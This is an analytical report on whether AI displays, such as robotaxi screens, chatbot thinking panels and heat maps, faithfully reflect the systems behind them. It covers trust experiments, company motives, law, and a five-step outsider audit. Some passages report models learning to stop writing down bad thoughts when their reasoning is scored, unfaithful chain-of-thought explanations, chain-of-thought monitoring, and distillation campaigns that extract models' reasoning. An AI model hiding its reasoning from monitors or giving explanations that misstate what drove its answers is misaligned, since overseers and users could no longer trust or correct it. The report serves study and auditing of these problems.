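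Whether the extra anxiety was justified is harder to decide. The mistakes had no effect on the driving, so the passengers' worry was unfounded in the simulator. But they couldn't have known that, and it would be reasonable to worry about a real car whose system got half of its descriptions wrong. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking the car's decisions instead. That makes a robotaxi ride less pleasant, but it is what someone supervising the car should do.

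#### Adjusting a display until people trust it

Mark Colley of University College London has run a series of experiments on what automated cars should show. In the earlier ones, colouring the objects a car had detected made people more aware of the situation but left their trust unchanged, while drawing the car's planned path increased trust. Drawing the predicted paths of other road users made the display more tiring to follow. People seem to gain confidence mainly from seeing what the car is about to do.

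Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, let software design the display. It could vary 16 settings, such as whether to draw the planned path and how transparent to make it. For many of the 74 participants, the software proposed a design, played a short simulated drive, collected the person's ratings and used them to choose the next design. With x for the settings, it searched for designs that did well on several ratings at once:

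maximise trust(x), perceived safety(x), predictability(x), … and minimise mental effort(x)

These are all opinions, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the car deserves them.

On the second and third days, the software kept adjusting some people's designs and left others' designs unchanged. Among people with adjusted designs, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days, and perceived safety rose from 1.4 to 2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Their trust was also higher overall than that of people with fixed designs. The gap in perceived safety widened over time, but the gap in trust did not widen significantly, so some of it may have existed on the first day.

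The simulated car drove no better on the third day than on the first. Colley and colleagues don't claim that people's trust became more accurate, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure how aware people were of the situation or how well they would take over. They also think part of the improvement was due to novelty. The method could just as easily optimise something else, such as how quickly people notice a cyclist the car has missed, and it might then produce a very different screen.

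### Displays that help people catch errors

Some of the best evidence for useful displays comes from cars that show how uncertain they are. Colley and colleagues describe two driving studies from 2013 in which these displays had opposite effects on self-reported trust. Beller and colleagues used a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty, which increased both trust and awareness of the situation. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars, and drivers who saw them trusted the automation less but took control sooner. A company that judged the bars by a trust survey would probably drop them, even though drivers need to take over quickly when the automation is performing poorly.

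Omeiza and colleagues report that a heartbeat animation by Kunze and colleagues, which showed several levels of uncertainty, helped people calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. Another display, at the edge of the driver's vision, reduced workload and improved how drivers took over control.

These displays can help people tell when to rely on the system because they look different when it is less reliable. A display that always looks equally convincing, like the uniformly realistic streets in Tesla's Reality View, gives people no reason to rely on the system less when they should. An uncertainty display also needs an accurate estimate of the uncertainty. If a car fails to detect something on the road and still computes low uncertainty, the heartbeat will stay calm.

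A display can also help by showing people where to check for themselves. Truss and colleagues cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps improved the work of factory inspectors and of specialists who read medical images. With heat maps, the inspectors caught 93.0% of defective circuit boards, up from 82.0%. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of defective and good boards they judged correctly, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. These figures come from the text that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the circuit board, presumably from details the researchers supplied.

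Given these two figures, the share of good boards the inspectors passed must have risen from about 95.2% to 99.6%, so they weren't just rejecting more boards. They could still have improved by following a very accurate model more often, as in the made-up example. Testing their own judgement would require enough cases in which the model was wrong. The same caution applies to a meta-analysis that Truss and colleagues cite, which found that explanations improve people's performance on average, though the effect seems to depend on the task, the type of explanation and the user's expertise.

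Unlike the diet app's users, the inspectors could easily check what the display showed them. A heat map directed them to one component, which they could examine immediately, and they knew what it should look like. Someone who reads that a loan model gave most weight to income has nothing comparable to examine. Chatbot users can check the reasoning they are shown when it cites a page they can open or includes a sum they can redo, but not when it only describes a judgement.

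Misplaced confidence can also harm the system's developer. According to Sieker and colleagues, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) found that a few confident but wrong answers could damage people's trust in a system, and that the trust was slow to recover.

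## What do companies gain from what they show, and what limits them?

A display that raises trust can also raise sales, and one that exposes mistakes can drive customers away. Some companies have explained their choices about what to show in talks, announcements and replies to angry customers. These statements are also publicity, so they are most informative where the company admits something inconvenient.

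### Getting people to use the product

When Ryan Powell joined Waymo, the company didn't know whether anyone would get into a driverless car. He told an Institute of Design audience that designing for trust had been his team's core principle ever since. Waymo had reason to worry, since 48% of Americans in one poll said they would never get into a self-driving taxi (Link, 2020, *Why Waymo Is Pouring Money Into Its Driverless Car UX Design*).

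Waymo's engineers use a view that shows everything the car detects and what is affecting its behaviour, while riders see only a small part of this. According to Link, Waymo intentionally leaves out the numbers above nearby objects that show their predicted speed and path, because the full picture can overwhelm new riders. That is probably true, but the predictions are also among the easiest things for riders to check, because they can watch whether a cyclist follows the predicted path.

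Waymo's display shows people in more detail than cars. Riders can see arms and legs move, as well as wheelchairs and crutches, according to Google Design. Powell says this is because riders care most about other people. That reason is based on riders' psychology and would hold whatever the driving software prioritized.

Powell also makes a public-interest argument. About 1.35 million people die on the roads each year, and self-driving cars can't reduce that number unless people use them. If the cars are safer than human drivers, a screen that frightens riders away could lead to avoidable deaths. But evidence that the cars are safer has to come from crash records, since a reassuring screen would reassure riders just as well in a car that was no safer.

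Visible reasoning has helped sell chatbots too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that at briefings before o1's release, seeing the chain of thought live was usually the "aha" moment that convinced people it would be a big deal. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reproduces the post. The same week, an OpenAI spokesperson said that fuller summaries would give users "more clarity and confidence in its responses", quoted in iClarified's *OpenAI Announces Updated 'Chain of Thought' for o3-mini* (2025). The diet-app experiment suggests that a company can make users more confident in a system without making the system clearer to them.

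In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic put trust first among its reasons for showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw thinking. But it also warned that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss". A company that cared only about the impression the display made would have had little reason to include the warning.

### Protection from copying

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) names three factors in the decision to hide o1's raw reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning,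 and disliked the decision. A few months later Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", according to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article.

Reasoning text is valuable to a rival because it contains far more to imitate than the answer does. In the earlier billing example, the answer was 600 tokens and the reasoning was 8,000. A model trained on both can learn the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion.

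In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

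Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. The report calls copying a model's reasoning in this way a form of intellectual property theft.

The threat seems real, though Anthropic also uses its post to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. It is less certain how much hiding the reasoning helps. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic says MiniMax was targeting coding and tool use, which a rival can partly learn from answers and actions. DeepSeek's prompts also show that a rival can ask for a substitute when it can't get the original reasoning. Google says copying doesn't typically put average users at risk, so hiding the reasoning protects the company while users lose information.

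Hiding the model's reasoning so that OpenAI can monitor it could benefit users. The company wanted the model to reason freely so that staff could look for signs of problems such as manipulation. It therefore chose not to train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it didn't want to show users reasoning that might violate those policies. Asimov's Addendum describes the underlying fear that if the reasoning were public, OpenAI would have an incentive to clean it up, and the model might learn to stop writing down its bad thoughts. The small Gemini 4 Argon training run suggests that models do learn this when a scorer can see their reasoning.

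But a company can show text to users without training the model on their reactions. Anthropic published Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking without giving it the character training that shaped the answers, and accepted that readers would see some "incorrect, misleading, or half-baked thoughts". So OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to train on the text, but it is a reason to hide the text only if the company doubts it could resist the pressure to tidy it.

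### Clutter, speed and embarrassment

In May 2025 Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. Developers protested in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum. A Google product manager replied, without giving a figure, that very few users of the Gemini app read the thoughts, so summaries made a better product there. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* identifies him as Logan Kilpatrick. Low readership is a good reason to hide the text behind a button, but a weaker reason to replace it, because the few people who press the button presumably want to read it.

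Reducing clutter also doesn't explain why Google removed raw thoughts from its API first. Kilpatrick wrote that Google had already removed them from the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Gemini, but had left them in AI Studio because developers needed them. Text sent through an API appears on a user's screen only if a developer puts it there, but an API is the easiest place to collect reasoning in bulk. A desire to prevent copying would better explain why Google started with the API, although Kilpatrick didn't mention copying.

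Speed is a more convincing reason in some cases. Anthropic leaves thinking text out by default on its newer models so that answers start sooner, and developers can measure the difference. But the software developer Goedecke argues that OpenAI promoted a workaround for its own secrecy as a convenience. In OpenAI's older interface, an app sends back the whole conversation with each new request. Because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from the app, the app can't send it back, and the model loses it. OpenAI's newer interface handles the hidden reasoning itself, and OpenAI promoted it as "faster, more flexible and easier". Goedecke calls the promotion "a bit underhanded" but doesn't object to the secrecy itself.

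None of these companies has said that it hides reasoning to save money. Summaries cost money to produce, although Anthropic's *Claude 4* reports that the company used a smaller model for them when it introduced them. Tesla runs a billion-parameter model in the car to draw a picture that, as described, the driving model doesn't use, so the company must think the picture is worth a good deal of computing power.

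Raw reasoning can also embarrass a company. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. His explanation for OpenAI's policy, which he called cynical, was that the company realised people would notice how incoherent the text was. He had no inside knowledge, but OpenAI came close to admitting a related motive when it said it didn't want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users".

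Legal liability probably also limits what companies show, because a detailed display creates evidence, though there is no company statement to cite on this. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, US investigators found from its data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian. If a screen had shown this to the person in the driver's seat, it could have helped prevent the crash, but it could also have given a lawyer vivid evidence. Showing more also means making more claims that someone can later prove false.

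### Did DeepSeek make its rivals show more?

DeepSeek released R1, with its full reasoning visible to users, in January 2025. On 31 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that R1 had pushed the company towards revealing more. Weil added that OpenAI would soon show "a bunch more" because power users wanted it, but would have to balance this against the risk of copying. On 6 February, OpenAI gave o3-mini more detailed reasoning summaries. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, noted that the change followed R1's release. OpenAI's executives had linked the change to R1 before making it, which is stronger evidence of R1's influence than the timing alone.

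The case is weaker for the other companies. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking later in February, and Grok 3 also displayed its reasoning. *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, an article in the industry newsletter Interconnects, observed that the companies gave different reasons, but that users clearly enjoyed the text and it built trust. Anthropic's stated reasons were trust, alignment research and how interesting it is to watch Claude think. It may have felt pressure from DeepSeek, but its announcement doesn't mention any.

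The opening was also partial and short-lived. OpenAI still showed only summaries, and by the end of May 2025 Google had withdrawn Gemini's raw reasoning from AI Studio and Anthropic had introduced summaries. Competition from DeepSeek did lead companies to show users more for a time, but they remained worried about copying.

### Why faithful displays may be undersupplied

Most buyers can tell whether a display is attractive and easy to follow, but not whether it accurately reflects what the system is doing. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what can happen in such markets with the example of used cars. If buyers can't distinguish good cars from bad ones, they offer a price based on average quality, and owners of good cars don't sell because the price is too low.

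Suppose users would pay $4 a month more for a faithful thinking panel and nothing more for a decorative one, and that making a panel faithful costs the company $3 a month per user. A faithful panel could then benefit both the users and the company. But if users can't tell the two apart and believe that half of all panels are faithful, they will pay only $2 extra for any panel. A company with a faithful panel then loses $1 a month on each user, while a company with a decorative one gains $2.

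The danger of being found out can change this. If c is the cost of making a display faithful, q the chance that customers discover an unfaithful one and L the business the company would then lose, faithfulness pays for itself when

q · L > c

If a company would spend $2 million to make a display faithful and lose $50 million if caught with an unfaithful one, a 1% chance of being caught gives an expected loss of $0.5 million, which is too small to justify the spending. At 10%, the expected loss is $5 million, so making the display faithful is worth the money.

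Faithful displays may be easier to provide than they seem, because engineers need faithful readouts for their own work. Waymo's engineers have a detailed view, and Tesla's can attach probes to the driving network. When such a tool already exists, the company mainly has to decide how much of it to show users.

#### What pushes the other way

Repeated use raises the chance of discovery. If a rider has a chance p of noticing a mismatch on each ride, the chance of noticing at least one in n rides is

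1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, that is about 39% after 500 rides, and a service with many riders will soon have some who post videos. However, riders can see when the screen doesn't match the street, but not whether it matches the software. A company can therefore stop the complaints by making the picture look more like the street, even if it then matches the software less well. With a thinking panel, p may be close to zero, because users have nothing like the street to compare it with.

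Professional buyers are harder to please. One developer told Google that developers couldn't diagnose problems accurately without the raw reasoning, and VentureBeat pointed out that businesses could turn to open models such as DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Google's staff conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the "depth and nuance" developers needed. Kilpatrick went further, writing that raw thoughts could become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models take on more complex work. But Gemini 3 still offers developers only summaries, so the protest apparently hasn't won them access to the raw text.

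Lawsuits increase what a company can lose from a misleading display. They can lead it to correct the display, but also to show less, since a blank panel contains no false statements. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the law punishes omissions as well as misstatements.

### Deception that is meant to help

Designers have long misled users partly for the users' own benefit. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. In one of its examples, an American telephone exchange from the 1960s connected callers to a wrong number when it failed to route a call properly. Callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again, which usually worked. In another, a physical therapy robot under-reports how hard patients are pushing so that they go beyond what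 they believed they could do.

Adar and colleagues argue that researchers should study such designs openly instead of treating all deception as a fault to remove. But their two examples differ in who benefits. The patient wants to recover and would probably forgive the robot on learning the truth. The caller got a working connection, but the telephone company also kept a reputation for reliability it hadn't earned, and the caller took the blame. A company that profits from a deception is badly placed to decide that it is benevolent.

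Companies can serve themselves through dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into something against their interests. In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) took five known kinds (nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action) and imagined each one applied to explanations. A company could put an explanation behind so many clicks, or fill it with so much detail, that people give up. It could also use the explanation to promote other products, choose default settings that hide what users would want to know, or demand more personal data in return for an explanation.

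These were thought experiments, and real designs can be hard to classify. Anthropic omits the thinking text by default, which resembles a setting that favours the company, but developers can change it with one line of code, and omitting the text improves speed. People using the finished app can't change the setting, so the default looks more obstructive from their side.

#### The case for simplification

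No display can show everything, and even a small addition can be too much. In Colley's experiments, showing predicted paths made the screen more tiring to follow. Someone who has ordered a taxi doesn't want to monitor the system as an engineer would. On this view, a display has to leave things out to be informative, and critics who call every omission deceptive are asking for a display that no one could read.

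Kambhampati makes a similar point about reasoning. A teacher may solve a new problem after many false starts, then explain it in whatever order helps students most. Nobody would call that dishonest, because the students want to learn the solution, not how the teacher found it. But a user who opens a thinking panel to decide whether to rely on an answer may need to know about the false starts. Kambhampati says the issue with summaries is how far they reflect what the model did.

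The defence works when users would have acted the same way had they known what the designers left out. Most riders wouldn't do anything differently if they learned that a parked van was missing from the screen. But the taxpayer would have looked up the income threshold had they known the chatbot was guessing.

### Two demonstrations that misled

A company can film a promotional demonstration many times and publish the best attempt, while a display in daily use has to work on every drive or question. Two well-documented cases of promotional videos are therefore evidence of how companies have advertised AI, but not of what their products' displays show.

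In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car traveling from a house to the company's offices. It opened with a statement that the car was driving itself and that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (2023), Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy testified in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, that the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance in 3D. He said that drivers took over during practice runs and that a test car hit a fence while trying to park itself. He also said the aim was to portray what Tesla could build, not what customers could use in 2016, a distinction the opening statement didn't make.

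In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw, responding at once to a drawing of a duck and a game of rock, paper, scissors. Parmy Olson (2023), a Bloomberg columnist, reported in *Google's Gemini Looks Remarkable, But It's Still Behind OpenAI* that Google had actually given the model still frames and typed prompts. For the hand game, Google's technical post showed that the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that it was a game. Google disclosed in the video's YouTube description that it had reduced delays and shortened the outputs, but not that the conversation hadn't happened live. Google said that the prompts and outputs were real.

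Within days, outsiders learned how Google had made its video, because the company had published the prompts. They waited more than six years for the details of Tesla's video, which came out because a lawsuit forced an engineer to answer questions under oath.

### When is a display deceptive under US law?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US ban on deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets three conditions:

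1. There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Both pictures and words can be deceptive, and even a literally true statement can be deceptive if the overall impression is false.

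In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court found a television commercial deceptive because viewers believed they were seeing proof of its claim. The commercial appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper immediately after shaving cream was applied, but the "sandpaper" was loose sand on plexiglass. The Court ruled this way even though a razor could shave real sandpaper after a long soak. It accepted that an advertiser may film mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights, as long as the picture isn't offered as proof of a claim about the product.

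The distinction also applies to AI displays. Waymo's flat blue boxes are closer to the mashed potato, since no rider takes them as proof of the shape of other cars. A pedestrian on the screen is closer to the sandpaper, because the rider takes it as proof that the car has detected someone. If the driving software had no access to that detection, the FTC could argue that the picture misled people about safety, which would almost certainly be material. The FTC would have to show what reasonable riders believe, perhaps with a survey, and it would need access to the company's records to show what the software does.

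A disclosure can prevent deception only if the people concerned are likely to see it. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text is a summary. Whether that notice is enough for someone using an app would depend on what the app says and on whether the difference between a summary and the original affects what users do.

### Tesla in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla over its advertising in November 2023, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The DMV argued that the cars couldn't drive autonomously when Tesla ran the advertisements and still couldn't. After a hearing, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days each.

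In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalties (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address the term "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing and had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla would avoid suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

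The regulator won on the substance, and Tesla kept selling cars. The case concerned two names and related claims. Nothing in the DMV's announcements suggests it examined the picture on the car's screen.

Tesla also gained from complying, because ending Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada steered owners towards FSD, a paid feature. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) notes that the DMV's deadline fell on the day Tesla stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 and made it a $99 monthly subscription. The old price equals about 81 monthly payments. Subscribers decide each month whether to keep paying, so Tesla now has more reason to care how FSD looks from the driver's seat.

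Customers have found it harder to win as a group. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order letting Californian customers sue Tesla as a class over its statements about self-driving (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

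A claim about the display would avoid part of this problem, since everyone who uses the feature sees much the same thing. But many buyers see the display properly only after paying, so it would be harder to argue that the display persuaded them to buy. Monthly subscriptions weaken that objection, because a subscriber has seen the display before each renewal.

### Rules in the United Nations and the European Union

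UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Countries that apply it use it to approve new cars. It requires the car to show the driver whether the system is on, monitor the driver's attention, and give escalating warnings when it lapses. The design must guard against drivers relying too much on the system or misunderstanding which mode it is in. The regulation also addresses how manufacturers describe such systems to customers.

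The regulation's display rules mainly cover the system's status and the driver's duties. They don't appear to include a test of whether a pedestrian drawn on the screen matches what the planner is using. Even an accurate picture could conflict with the regulation's aim if it were so convincing that drivers stopped watching the road.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to risk. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The people who oversee these systems must be able to understand their limits and stay aware of people's tendency to trust machines too much. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

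The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for those with high-risk uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

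The Act does much less about the displays in everyday products. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, and its provider mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. That duty doesn't require a thinking panel to match the model's reasoning. Cars come largely under separate vehicle rules.

### Has any case or rule turned on the display itself?

No court or regulator appears to have decided a case on whether a driving screen or thinking panel matched the system behind it. The Tesla cases were about product names and advertising claims. UN Regulation 171 covers driving screens, but not whether they accurately reflect the driving software.

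The law goes further on explanations of credit decisions. Under US Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so they must be faithful to how the lender made the decision. A lender that gave a fairwashed list of rules as its explanation would risk breaking this requirement, however sensible the list looked.

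The EU's highest court reached a similar position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that data-protection law entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests. This lets a company protect its model from rivals while someone outside the company checks the explanation.

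## How can someone outside the company test a display?

A court can make a company hand over its records, but a buyer, journalist or auditor usually has to start with the product and whatever the company has published. They can still learn a good deal in five steps:

1. Find out where the display comes from.
2. Count what it leaves out and what it invents on recorded cases.
3. Change an input that the display presents as decisive, then one that it omits, and see whether the system behaves differently.
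4. Test whether people who see the display predict the system's failures better than people who don't.
5. Check whether the display shows doubt and error as readily as success.

### Step 1: Where does the display come from?

The tester should ask which model or program makes the display, what input it receives, whether it runs before or after the system acts, and whether the system uses its output. Anthropic's documentation covers most of this for Claude's thinking summaries. For Tesla's Reality View, the answers come mainly from Musk's posts and other people's interpretations of them.

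*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an outsider might see into four tiers: internal activations, raw reasoning text, processed text such as a summary, and the explanation in the finished interface. Evidence from one tier may not hold for another, so a company can't defend its summaries by citing a study of raw reasoning.

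Knowing how a display is produced can rule out some claims about it. If a program draws the picture on a self-driving car's screen after the car has chosen its path, the picture didn't cause the choice. But the tester mostly has to take the company's word for how the product works. Filming the screen and the road together gives a partial check on timing, though a picture that appears late could still show information the car used.

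### Step 2: What does it leave out or invent?

To test a car's display, one reviewer can watch only the road footage and list the road users near the car, while another lists what the screen showed. Comparing the lists reveals what the display missed and what it showed that wasn't there. The reviewers should count these errors separately, because a missing cyclist is usually worse than an extra parked car.

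Comparing a car's screen with the road tests whether the display matches the car's surroundings. Checking whether it also matches what the software was doing is possible only with the company's logs. The same check on a thinking summary requires the model's raw thinking text.

Suppose an auditor checks 60 encounters with pedestrians, each from a different drive, and finds no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of 60 clean cases is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

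p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

So the result is compatible with a mismatch in about one encounter in 20. The rule of three gives nearly the same upper limit, 3/60 = 5%. By the same rule, lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 cases with no mismatch.

If the auditor finds 9 mismatches in 60, the estimated mismatch rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 26.6%. The true rate could plausibly be one in 14 or more than one in four, so a journalist who reports the 15% should also report the interval.

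These figures assume that the auditor picked independent cases at random. Sixty frames from one drive are closer to a single case, and a company that supplies the clips can choose flattering ones. Random cases also include few failures. In the invented set of 1,000 encounters used earlier, the screen showed the pedestrian clearly in three of the car's failures, and a random sample of 60 would miss all three about 83% of the time. An auditor therefore also needs a separate collection of known failures.

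Reviewing hundreds of cases by hand is slow, but an AI judge can be an unreliable substitute. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade a smaller model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the smaller model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. Its grade matched the human grade in 42% of 59 cases, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53%. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a coherent explanation of a flaw that couldn't occur. Newer models will probably do better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but an auditor should still test the judge on cases that people have already graded.

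### Step 3: Does changing the stated reason change the behaviour?

Anyone can run this test on a chatbot. Suppose a user asks which of two laptops to buy and mentions that their boss likes brand A. The chatbot recommends A, and the thinking panel gives A's longer battery life as the reason. The tester asks the same question 30 times in each of three versions:

| Version of the question | Recommends A |
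|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 |
| Battery figures swapped | 25 of 30 |
| Remark about the boss deleted | 8 of 30 |

In this made-up case, battery life made little difference. The boss's opinion mattered a lot, and the panel left it out.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of test in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which left the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. An investigation costs about $1–2, which even a small newsroom could afford.

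They labelled an edit as having an effect only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. The wide margins make sense because, with 30 answers per version, a 20-point gap could easily be due to chance. They also excluded edits that changed several things at once.

If nothing changes, the stated reason may still have mattered, as with the two vehicles at the T-junction. And the tester can try only the omitted factors they think of.

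Cars are harder to test. Researchers have erased objects from camera images and inserted false reasons, but only in models they could run themselves. An outsider with a closed track could place a dummy pedestrian by a crossing on some runs and leave it out on others. They would need to repeat each version, because only 5.7% of the objects that Panda and colleagues erased kept exactly the same rank over three runs.

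A tester who can upload images can check a heat map by covering the hottest region, then an equally large region elsewhere, and comparing the results. The randomisation test, which scrambles the network's weights, requires the company's cooperation unless the model is open.

### Step 4: Can people predict the failures?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version of this test for language models. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed one. The predictor then guesses again with the model's explanation added.

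Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with people and with AI judges. They told the people to predict what the "robot" would answer, not what was true. Explanations helped both groups. A weaker AI judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. The judges could apparently decline to answer, so some of this gain may have come from their guessing more often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that explanations improved predictions for every model it evaluated, although another model made the predictions.

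A test of a product's display would work better with separate groups, one that sees the display and one that doesn't, since people may improve just by looking at a case twice. The cases should include plenty of failures, and the score should count false alarms. Suppose people without the display predict failure in 40% of the cases that fail and 20% of those that succeed, while people with it predict failure in 70% and 50%. The gap is 20 points in both groups, so the display has made people more suspicious but no better at telling which cases will fail.

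A display built from a model's activations may still fail the test. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe another model's activations in words, and it predicted the effects of edits no better than it did from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had changed the behaviour.

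A display that passes is useful, but it may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation whenever it was wrong, would pass easily.

### Step 5: Does it show doubt as readily as success?

The tester collects equal numbers of successes and failures, hides the outcomes, and asks reviewers whether each display shows any sign of doubt. If they see doubt in 6 of 30 failures and 5 of 30 successes, the display gives users almost no warning of failure. A good test also includes conditions that should make a system less certain, such as fog for a car or a question with a missing fact for a chatbot.

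If a display shows no sign of doubt, the system may have been confident and wrong, or the display may have left out the system's doubts. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop hedging and changes of mind from the raw reasoning, though they didn't test this. To tell which happened, the tester needs the raw text or the probabilities the system computed.

### What the company could provide

| Step | What an outsider can do alone | What needs the company's help |
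|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | Read documentation, film the timing | Confirming what the acting system receives |
| 2. Omissions and inventions | Compare a car's screen with the road | Comparing the display with logs or raw reasoning |
| 3. Changed inputs | Edit prompts and images, stage track tests | Changing the internal state, replaying recorded drives |
| 4. Prediction | Run the study on failures already known | Getting a fuller record of failures |
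| 5. Doubt | Compare displays for successes and failures | Checking the probabilities the system computed |

#### Labels

The easiest way for a company to help is to label the display in the app, with text such as "summary written by another model" or "generated picture, not used for driving". A label reveals no trade secrets and raises no privacy problem, but it only helps with step 1, and users may soon stop noticing it.

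Li and colleagues propose stating claims about written reasoning more fully. Each statement names the property claimed and the text examined, and marks each link from the model to the person or program checking it as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority. The assistant's written reasoning mentioned the false claim in 73% of cases, but tests hadn't established that the text matched the computation. The university therefore shouldn't show the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

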